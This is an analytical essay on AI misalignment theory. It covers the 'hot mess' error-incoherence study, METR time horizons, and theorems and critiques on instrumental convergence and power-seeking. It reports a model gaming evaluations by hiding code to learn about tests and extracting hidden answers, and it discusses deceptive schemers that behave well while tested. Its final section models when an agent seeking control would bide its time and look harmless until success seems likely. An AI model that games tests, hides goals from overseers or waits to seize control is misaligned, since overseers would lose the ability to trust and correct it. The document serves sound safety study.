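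Sohl-Dickstein describes this as a pilot study of subjective judgements by a small group of similar people. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question in different ways. They may also have assumed that something had no goals because they could not work out what its goals were. He suggests that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand fewer of the crow's actions.

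The survey question asked both how well one fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A person who raises a family, runs a business and sings in a choir has several goals but need not undermine any of them. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the post that reported the survey, objected that its notion of coherence favours simple responses to a stimulus. Sohl-Dickstein had placed a thermostat among the most coherent entities, but a thermostat seems to pursue a goal only in the narrow range of situations it was built for. For a similar reason, Kenton and colleagues refused to count a thermostat by itself as an agent.

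### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with repeated measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how much its results scatter around their own average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

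error incoherence = total variance over all questions / total error over all questions

The calculation is simplest for coding tasks, where a program either passes a test (1) or fails it (0). If a model passes a test in a fraction p of its runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p).

| Passes in 30 runs | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
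|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

When a model improves from 6 passes to 24, its error falls by three quarters, but its error incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Incoherence rises only because the bias shrinks while the variance stays the same.

For a single test, error incoherence equals the pass rate, which is also the chance that a fresh attempt will succeed after one has failed. Across several tests, error incoherence can differ between models with the same average pass rate. A model that passes each of two tests half the time has an error of 0.5 and an error incoherence of 0.5. A model that always passes one and never passes the other has the same error, but its error incoherence is 0.

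In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The tasks included GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. In SWE-bench Verified, the models had to fix 500 real software problems. They also answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples shown before each question.

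On the multiple-choice questions, Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models could give a probability for each option. An uncertain model could therefore spread its probability across the options in the same way every time, instead of guessing a different answer each time. The main results for these questions use a measure based on logarithms of the probabilities, but the overall pattern was the same with squared error.

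### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error incoherence was higher on questions with longer reasoning and on software problems where a model took more actions. On GPQA, Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models also made more errors when their reasoning was longer. Both bias and variance grew, but variance grew faster. The evidence from the safety questions is weaker because the multiple-choice results omit the question sets that showed no noticeable trend.

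Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were almost as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. The same was true for software problems when the researchers compared attempts that took more actions with attempts at the same problem that took fewer.

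This comparison still does not show that long reasoning makes a model erratic, because a long argument may be able to support more of the wrong answers. Suppose a question has options A to D, the right answer is A, and 60% of both short and long attempts choose it. If a short argument can support only A or B, every wrong short attempt chooses B. If a long argument can support any option, the wrong long attempts may be spread evenly over B, C and D. Measured by squared error, error incoherence is then 0.60 for the short attempts and 0.73 for the long ones, although their accuracy is the same. This explanation fits the coding tasks less well, because each test is only passed or failed, but different long solutions could still fail different tests.

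Users can also make a model reason for longer by giving it a larger reasoning budget. This slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but the reduction was much smaller than the increase that accompanied spontaneous long reasoning. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps a model backtrack and correct itself. They checked for this in Qwen3 by counting how often it wrote "Wait", but found no clear relationship. An attempt may also run long because it has already gone wrong.

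Averaging several attempts had a more predictable effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, as statistical theory predicts. In the last row of the table above, averaging four attempts would reduce variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and error incoherence from 0.80 to 0.50. With 32 attempts, error incoherence would be 0.11. A model that acts in the world can rarely use this remedy, because it usually cannot undo one attempt before making the next.

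### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, the researchers grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group and improved fastest on the hardest questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so the errors became less consistent, although the researchers call this trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted how incoherent the errors were better than model size did.

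The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* accuses the researchers of emphasising the results that suit them. According to the essay, consistency stayed the same or improved with model size in most of the experiments. Gemma 3's errors, for example, became more consistent in four of the five groups of MMLU questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the conclusion depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He counted two settings in which more intelligent systems made less consistent errors and one with mixed results.

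The two settings that favour him are the 2023 survey and an experiment with very small networks, while the results from actual language models are mixed. The evidence therefore supports the hot mess theory less well than it supports his more modest conclusion that greater size does not reliably make errors more consistent.

### Networks that imitate an optimiser

In the experiment with small networks, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to copy an optimiser. The optimiser moves in small steps of fixed size towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. The bowl curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes the descent harder. The training data contained 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. The transformers had 47,000 to 5 million parameters and learned to write out each step digit by digit.

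Each network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, relying on its own predictions. The researchers measured how far the final positions were from the lowest point. Larger networks finished closer, and bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

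The critic objects that bias can come from inability as well as from a wrong goal. A small network that stalls before reaching the minimum is not pursuing a different goal, so its bias is no evidence of how a superintelligent system would choose its goals. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction confusing. He answered that the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's size and its error have often held from toy systems up to capable models. He trusts such measurements more than thought experiments.

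The critic draws the same distinction as Everitt and colleagues, who measured a model's abilities before judging whether it used them. It also matters for the three walkers. The short-sighted walker stays at home every day, and the misinformed walker, if nothing corrects its belief, goes to the closed café every day. Each fails to get coffee in the same way every day, so both have an error incoherence of 0, as does a walker with no interest in coffee. A fall in bias may therefore mean that a system has a better goal, better information or more foresight.

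The experiment also differs in measuring variance between starting points, whereas the tests of language models measure variance between repeated attempts at one question. Repeating a run from the same starting point would have given the same path, because the networks always produced their most likely output.

### Why errors might become more random

Hägele and colleagues did not test what causes the rise in error incoherence, but they give two reasons to expect it. One is that a language model is a dynamical system, in which each output leads to the next by some rule, and very few such systems act as optimisers of a fixed objective. The critic replied that very few produce grammatical English either, yet language models do because developers train them to. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said that developers have to work for every useful property, including reliable optimisation and the right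 goal, and that it is unclear which of these developers will achieve first.

The other reason is that random errors accumulate over a long run unless something corrects them. But constant errors accumulate as well, and in the simplest case they accumulate faster. If each step adds a constant error b and independent noise with variance v, then after n steps

bias² = n²b² and variance = nv

Suppose each step adds a constant error b = 0.1 and an independent random error with variance v = 0.09. Error incoherence, the random share of the expected squared error, is then 0.90 after one step, 0.47 after ten and 0.08 after a hundred. Accumulation alone would therefore make long runs fail more consistently. Incoherence can rise with run length only if random errors compound, as when one early mistake changes every later step, or if something corrects the constant errors more effectively than the random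 ones.

### How often, how consistently and how capably

Error incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not how often the model errs. The critic imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It hardly ever fails, but it counts as extremely incoherent because almost all of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

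Sohl-Dickstein accepts both descriptions. He would still prefer the first model to one whose rare errors were consistent. If the first model pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, the goal would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time, so the bad behaviour would be less likely to have a cumulative effect. He makes an exception for a model whose training rewarded the wrong goal. He notes that AI companies work hard to reduce the total error but make no meaningful effort to control how that error divides into bias and variance.

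The critic also accuses the researchers of assuming away deceptive schemers, systems that hide a goal of their own. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer fits easily into the framework, because it would consistently cause an outcome that people did not want, which is bias. That is true once the schemer acts on its hidden goal, but if it behaves well whenever anyone is testing it, the tests will not detect this bias, and any unintentional mistakes it makes may look random.

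Varied behaviour can also serve a single goal. A player of rock, paper, scissors does best against a skilled opponent by choosing at random, so an observer who expected the same move each time would mistake good play for noise. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* raises the related objection that error incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

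A system can also be less coherent than another and still be more capable. In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An entity that applies 90% of a capability of 10 would then have an effectiveness of 9, while one that applies only half of a capability of 100 would have an effectiveness of 50.

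A commenter on the critic's essay finds it plausible that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is obviously more capable. The commenter also suggests that a roundworm may be more coherent than a human, but that a young civilisation of orcas would be much safer living next to the roundworm than next to humans. A much more capable system is therefore not much safer for being less coherent than a human, because with enough resources it can waste half of them and still overpower its neighbours.

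### What the researchers changed

In a comment under the critic's essay, one of the paper's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion. This author wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what the team had measured. They had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt are related.

An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* said that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". The revised abstract says instead that their failures become more incoherent, and it renames the measure from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence". Both versions predict that AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

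Hägele and colleagues made larger changes to the accompanying blog post. They had called the results "evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents, and now call them "a piece of evidence". They narrowed the claim "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to cover only errors. They also added a warning that their method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the original post, which he said they had written much more hastily than the paper, but continued to defend the paper.

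### Models that complete longer tasks

Some readers found the theory hard to reconcile with models completing increasingly long tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

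The latest figures are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are increasingly hard to measure.

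The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models can complete only much shorter tasks in real work at those companies, and that the gap is widening.

Even so, longer time horizons are compatible with the findings on error incoherence, because time horizons depend on how often a model fails, while error incoherence depends on how its failures vary. Suppose a model has a 1% chance at each step of a slip that ruins the task. It will complete a 69-step task about half the time. If the chance falls to 0.5%, it will do the same for a 138-step task. Its time horizon has doubled, but its failures are just as accidental as before. If people then give it longer tasks, accidents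 can remain common.

METR's results also show that many failures are not random. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If these thirds are exact, error incoherence for whole tasks cannot exceed about 0.17, whatever the success rate on the mixed third. It would be 0.5 if GPT-5 had an even chance of success on every task. METR runs each task only six times, so GPT-5 may sometimes be able to do a few of the tasks it always failed. But most of the error in this range seems to come from tasks that GPT-5 could not do, which is a limit on its ability and not evidence of a wrong goal.

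A model that completes a 12-hour task must keep its actions directed at one result for a long time. Hägele and colleagues found that models fail erratically on long tasks, but they did not measure the consistency of successful runs, so their finding does not show that a model is erratic when it succeeds. If a model had a harmful goal, its successful runs would do the most damage.

Training can also give a model the wrong target. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe their own tasks had no meaningful gap of the second kind. They worry that where such a gap exists, it will come to make up most of the error, because greater capability reduces the other parts but not this one.

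OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol may be an example of consistent failure. In its June evaluation of the model, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Random slips do not easily explain these attempts, since each required several steps towards a better score. METR cautions that the prompts and software used in an evaluation can affect the rate of cheating, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated the attempts.

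## Whether seeking power requires a maximiser

A model that fails at random on long tasks is not an exact maximiser, and neither is a satisficer or the short-sighted walker. But the usual argument for instrumental convergence describes a maximiser. If the argument works only for maximisers, imperfections might make an agent safe.

In 2021, Alexander Turner, Rohin Shah and others proved that most reward functions in a class of simple environments make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended this result to agents that don't choose optimally, as long as their way of choosing is retargetable. This means roughly that changing an agent's parameters can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

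### Six versions of Pac-Man

The example comes from Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. In a simplified version, going left leads into a ghost, while going right lets Pac-Man end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Two of the three outcomes therefore require Pac-Man to survive the first move.

Suppose an agent's utilities for the three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table shows how likely Pac-Man is to survive for each combination of the six orders and four ways of choosing. The minimiser picks the outcome with the lowest utility. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

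| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Noisy chooser, temperature 1 | Satisficer, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |

The maximiser and the noisy chooser favour survival in four orders and death in two. The minimiser does too, although it dies in a different pair. The satisficer favours survival in the two orders where death is worth 0. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both reach the threshold, so survival and death are equally likely. It never favours death. (A caption in the paper gives two thirds as the share of orders that favour survival for all four procedures, but for the satisficer the paper's own figures show one third, with the rest tied.)

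Averaged over the six orders, an agent using any of these procedures survives exactly two thirds of the time, because two of the three outcomes involve survival. An agent that ignored utility and picked an outcome at random would survive just as often. Adding noise does not weaken the tendency to survive. Above a temperature of about 10.4, the noisy chooser is more likely to pick one of the two fruits, and so survive, than to die, even when death is its favourite outcome.

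### Counting the settings

To state the result generally, Turner and Tadepalli take a parameter setting, such as a list of utilities, and consider every version of it that results from shuffling its entries. They call this collection an orbit. The six orders in the table form one orbit. A procedure chooses outcomes in set B over those in set A for most settings, by a factor of n, if in every orbit

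number of settings that favour B ≥ n × number of settings that favour A

In Pac-Man, B contains the two fruits and A contains only death. Ties count for neither side, so the satisficer meets the condition for n = 2 because 2 ≥ 2 × 0.

A procedure is retargetable from A to B by a factor of n if there are n ways of shuffling its parameters that meet three conditions:

1. Each shuffle turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
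2. The result is always a setting that the procedure can use.
3. Two different shuffles never produce the same result, even from different starting settings.

To prove this, suppose an orbit contains k settings that favour A. The first shuffle turns them into k settings that favour B. These are all different because a shuffle is reversible, so it cannot turn two settings into one. Each of the other shuffles produces another k settings that favour B, and the third condition prevents any overlap. The orbit therefore contains at least nk settings that favour B.

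With utilities listed in the order death, cherry, apple, the Pac-Man maximiser chooses death when they are (10, 5, 0) or (10, 0, 5). Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry gives (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5). Swapping those of death and the apple gives (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). All four results are different, and the maximiser chooses a fruit in each, so n is 2.

Turner and Tadepalli extend this to any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. Examples include drawing a few options at random and taking the best, or using a quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction of options. The factor grows with the number of outcomes. If going right led to 500 outcomes and going left led to one, at least 500 times as many settings would favour right as left.

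### Agents that nobody can retarget

Some procedures do not meet the condition. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of an agent that always chooses death, so shuffling its utilities never makes it choose survival.

The formal condition is weaker than the word "retargetable" suggests. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random meets it trivially, because it never favours death and so has no settings that need shuffling. Such an agent has no goal, and its parameters do not affect its choices. The theorem therefore shows that survival is common among a wide range of agents, but not that all of them survive because survival helps them get something.

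An agent may also be impossible to retarget because it lacks ability. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to train an agent that leaves the first room, whatever the rewards for keys, swords and other items. Suppose a better algorithm can also explore the next three rooms, and its agent stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than a sword outside. Swapping the two rewards will then send the agent out to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. They think the only reason the trained agents of 2022 were not dangerous in this way is that they could not learn such complex sequences of actions.

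Whether an agent tends to seek power also depends on what it is choosing between. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it starts by going down the ladder. If a procedure values only the moves themselves, at least four times as many settings favour the other four moves as favour the ladder, so it tends to get the player killed. If it values the situations the moves lead to later, most settings favour the ladder, because most later situations require the player to be alive. An agent too short-sighted to see past its first move therefore has no tendency to protect itself, even if someone can easily retarget its moves. Turner and Tadepalli consider this kind of agent less worrying but less useful.

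### What the count leaves out

The theorem counts all the settings in an orbit equally, but training does not choose between them at random. Suppose a developer wants Pac-Man to run into the ghost, and so always gives death a utility of 10. Four of the six orders still favour survival, but every system this developer builds will go left, into the ghost.

A trained agent's goal is also distinct from its reward function. Turner and Tadepalli point out that rewards change how a network behaves but don't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations. They expect different reward functions to give agents different internal goals, in which case the count might apply to those goals too, but they call this speculation.

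The theorem also uses a milder sense of power than power over people. An agent has more power in a situation from which it could do well by a wider range of reward functions. Pac-Man gains power in this sense by not dying, and nobody else loses any. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

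David Thorstad, who described the trade-off between coherence and accuracy, also studies this gap between keeping options open and taking control. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- **Goal realisation:** power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
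- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Very few people want to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country can seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

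One argument for catastrophic pursuit is that developers will deploy AI systems with the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that the goals would have to be very wrong. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous, a system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or want something else so much that this concern hardly counted.

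Thorstad doubts that highly capable systems will go badly wrong by misunderstanding their instructions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours to speed up its trials. When Thorstad suggested this plan to GPT-4o, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That answer is weak evidence, because a model can describe the right action and then not take it, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did in the blocks task. But that lapse was far from catastrophic, so Thorstad's point that the misalignment would have to be extreme still holds.

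### Three objections to the theorems

Thorstad's objections are to the 2021 theorem, though he expects many of them to apply to its successors. One is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people could not simply turn off an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but nothing in the theorem implies that the agent has that aim. Being in a good position to achieve its goals is just as useful to an agent that wants to save the whales.

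His next objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, going in is optimal under most reward functions, by the same counting argument that made shutdown look unattractive. Similarly, suppose a Pac-Man player could choose which of ten pictures ends the game after dying. Ten outcomes would then involve death and two would involve survival. If all twelve had different utilities, a maximiser would survive under only one sixth of the possible rankings.

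Defenders of the theorem could accept this result, but then designers would have an easy way to keep agents harmless. Defenders could instead say that a sensible agent would regard all the pictures as much the same, but then the number of outcomes would no longer predict what the agent will do.

To escape the dilemma, defenders need a rule for which differences between outcomes matter, as Yudkowsky's argument about coherence did. They could count only the differences that training leads agents to care about. The world outside Dreamland would probably contain more of these, since people train AI systems to do things in the world and not to prefer one sheep to another. But the conclusion would then depend on facts about training that the theorem does not include.

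Thorstad's last objection is that the shuffled versions of an agent's values may have no bearing on how the agent behaves. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If blackmailing her is worth −150 and murdering her −500, these four values can be assigned to the four acts in 24 ways, 18 of which rank a crime highest. Adding more crimes to the list would raise this share, but it would not make him any more likely to commit one, because his genes and upbringing did not set his values at random. He argues that far from perfect training would likewise be enough for a superintelligent agent to learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

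This is a strong objection to giving all the orders equal weight. But it does not show that training will give an agent the right values, since an agent can learn what people value without coming to value it too. The comparison with a well-brought-up person assumes much of what is in dispute.

Thorstad may also ask for more than worried people need to show, because he looks for evidence that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument he examines, claims only that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. One sufficiently capable system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. However, a theorem about most settings gives little support to this narrower claim, which has to rest on evidence about how people train those systems.

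### Power as a wider range of prospects

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the claim in a more general model. In this model, an agent makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, until it reaches one of a limited number of outcomes. It has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over those outcomes.

Tarsney assumes that observers know almost nothing about the agent's goals, so he draws its utilities at random. The draw must not favour any outcome over another or rule out any range of utilities, and the chance of an agent that values every outcome equally must be zero. He then proves two main results:

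- If one position offers every prospect that another offers and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the position with more prospects.
- If a position extends the agent's prospects in every direction, a random agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept some cost or a small risk to reach it.

Survival roughly fits the first result, because an agent that stays alive can still do nothing, and the world would then be much as it would be if the agent had died. Money, energy and computing power fit the second if they make the agent more likely to succeed whatever its goal is.

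Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which of them a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and gets one of the other three at random. In another, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, and the others then have a probability of 1/6 each.

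| Agent | Value of ruling out one outcome | Value of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased: one outcome worth 0, three worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best, so we cannot predict which option an agent will choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

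The main exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected utility maximiser can't be in a better position than this, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. But if future AI systems live among many others of similar strength, as people do, seeking power will be risky and will often mean giving up other things, so the result predicts little about their behaviour.

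An agent can have absolute power without taking anything from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings but are so meek that each would accept whatever anyone else suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and refuse to give way. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent has reason to disempower others.

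### More options for an agent that errs

Tarsney assumes throughout that the agent maximises expected utility, so his results do not automatically apply to bounded agents. He calls the assumption substantive and doubts Yudkowsky's argument for it. Turner and Tadepalli's results cover imperfect choosers, but only when the agent chooses directly between final outcomes or plans.

A bounded agent that anticipates its own mistakes may even have reason to refuse extra options. Suppose one café sells only a drink worth 10, and another sells the same drink and one worth 0. A maximiser loses nothing by going to the second café. A noisy chooser at temperature 5 would order the better drink there only 88% of the time, for an average value of 8.8. If it knows this, it will prefer the first café. Beth had a similar reason for taking a longer route that avoided the donut store.

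The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out another reason to avoid a long menu of options: it takes longer to think about. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he also distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent's decision to seek power also depends on how likely it is to fail, what it would have to give up, and what else it could do.

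### Desires drawn at random

Gallow tests the claim with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia may care about its own actions as well as their results. How much it values one possible history of the world is independent of how much it values any other.

Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two complete plans. When there are more than two, some are more likely than others to be its favourite, and Gallow finds three biases. One is towards plans that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an uncertain plan is an average over many histories, so it tends to be middling, whereas a predictable plan is more likely to be either the best or the worst.

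Sia is also biased towards choices that leave it more choices later. Suppose a different prize is available on each of five days, and taking a prize ends the game. If each prize is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, Sia has an 80% chance of passing up the first one.

Finally, Sia tends to preserve its own desires. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two histories, while changing them leads to a third. If each of the three histories is equally likely to be the best, Sia will keep its desires two thirds of the time.

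These biases do not amount to a drive to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many plans start with roulette, so Gallow expects a random Sia to be much more likely to play roulette. He also warns that a bias towards an act does not make the act likely. For example, people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

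Gallow concludes that the claim of instrumental convergence contains some truth but is mostly false. He thinks it gives at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligence will lead to catastrophe by default.

One powerful reply is based on how many plans begin the same way. Suppose ten plans leave equal amounts to chance, and nine of them start by acquiring better tools. Of any two plans, either is equally likely to be preferred, but the best of the ten will start by acquiring tools 90% of the time. When critics of a draft raised a similar objection, Gallow agreed that the larger number of such plans counts in their favour. But he answered that they also leave more to chance, which counts against them, and said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

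Another reply is that Sia's desires are unlike ordinary goals. Someone who wants coffee values all the histories in which they get it about equally, whichever hand holds the cup. For Sia, changing the hand creates a new history with an unrelated value, so most of its possible desires resemble a wish to perform one exact series of twitches. An agent with a more ordinary goal might still have a general preference for survival or resources, even if Sia has none.

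Gallow also argues that some versions of the claim are trivial. If power means the ability to achieve one's ends at no cost, it is obviously useful, but free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. Tarsney replies that his results have practical content because they predict that some agents will accept costs and risks to gain power. The two philosophers otherwise disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gallow calls for research into what AI systems will want, and Tarsney says he has given no reason to think their goals will be anything like random.

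### Errors that nobody catches

All of these results assume that the agent can do what it has chosen to do. Turner and Tadepalli's random chooser, for example, picks one final outcome at random and then reaches it. They compare this to driving to a random destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random.

The earlier example of time horizons, with a 1% chance of a ruinous error at each step, can illustrate how much this assumption matters. Suppose the agent now catches some of its errors before they do irreversible damage. If errors are independent, its chance of success is

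(1 − 0.01 × share of errors it misses) ^ number of steps

| Errors caught | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

The numbers are invented. In this example, catching nine errors in ten lets the agent carry out a plan ten times as long with the same reliability.

An agent that is much less consistent than the first one in the table can do better if its errors are reversible. Suppose it goes the wrong way on 20% of its steps, but each wrong step only sets it back by one. It advances by 0.6 of a step on average, so it needs about 167 steps to reach a goal 100 steps away, and it is practically certain to get there. The agent in the table goes wrong on only 1% of its steps, but it fails almost two times in three because it can't correct its errors. Uncorrected error therefore limits an agent,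 rather than incoherence as such. For example, the car buyer with circular preferences can still buy a car.

The same calculation applies to retargetability. Suppose Pac-Man has to take 100 steps to reach either fruit, with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step. A maximiser that wants a fruit now gets it only 37% of the time, so death is more likely than survival in all six orders of utility. Like DQN in the first room, the agent is not retargetable from death to fruit. If it learns to catch nine in ten of these errors, survival again becomes more likely in four of the six orders, even if its preferences stay the same.

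A low success rate also gives people less protection if the agent can try more than once. An agent with a 37% chance of success per attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. But an agent trying to take control might not get five such attempts, because the first failure would probably alert people.

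## How ignorance and false beliefs change the danger

Whether many agents would want to take control is disputed, and is known as the question of instrumental convergence. An agent that does want control decides whether to try for it partly by how likely it thinks success is, and it may be wrong about that. If it expects only one chance, it has a reason to wait until it thinks the attempt will work.

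Suppose that control is worth 10 to the agent if the attempt succeeds, that failure costs it 90, and that doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent gives success a probability p, the expected value of trying is

10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90

so it tries only if p is above 90%. At 50%, trying is worth −40, so the agent gets on with its ordinary work and looks harmless. Once its estimate passes 90%, it changes course, although it wants exactly what it wanted before.

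### A goal that waits for its chance

An agent that puts its chances of success at 50% reaches the threshold for trying when it sees evidence that is nine times as likely if the attempt would succeed as if it would fail. An agent that puts its chances at 80% still expects to lose 10 by trying, but evidence 2.25 times as likely is enough to bring it to the threshold. Until they see such evidence, both behave just like an agent that puts its chances at 5%, and like one with no interest in control. An observer therefore cannot tell from a long record of good behaviour which of these agents produced it.

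The probability of success an agent needs before it will try depends on the stakes. If success were worth 90 and failure -10, the agent would try at any probability above 10%, so ignorance restrains an agent only if it has a lot to lose. People can also raise this threshold by improving the agent's ordinary situation. If success were worth 10 and failure -90, raising the value of doing nothing from 0 to 5 would raise the threshold from 90% to 95%.

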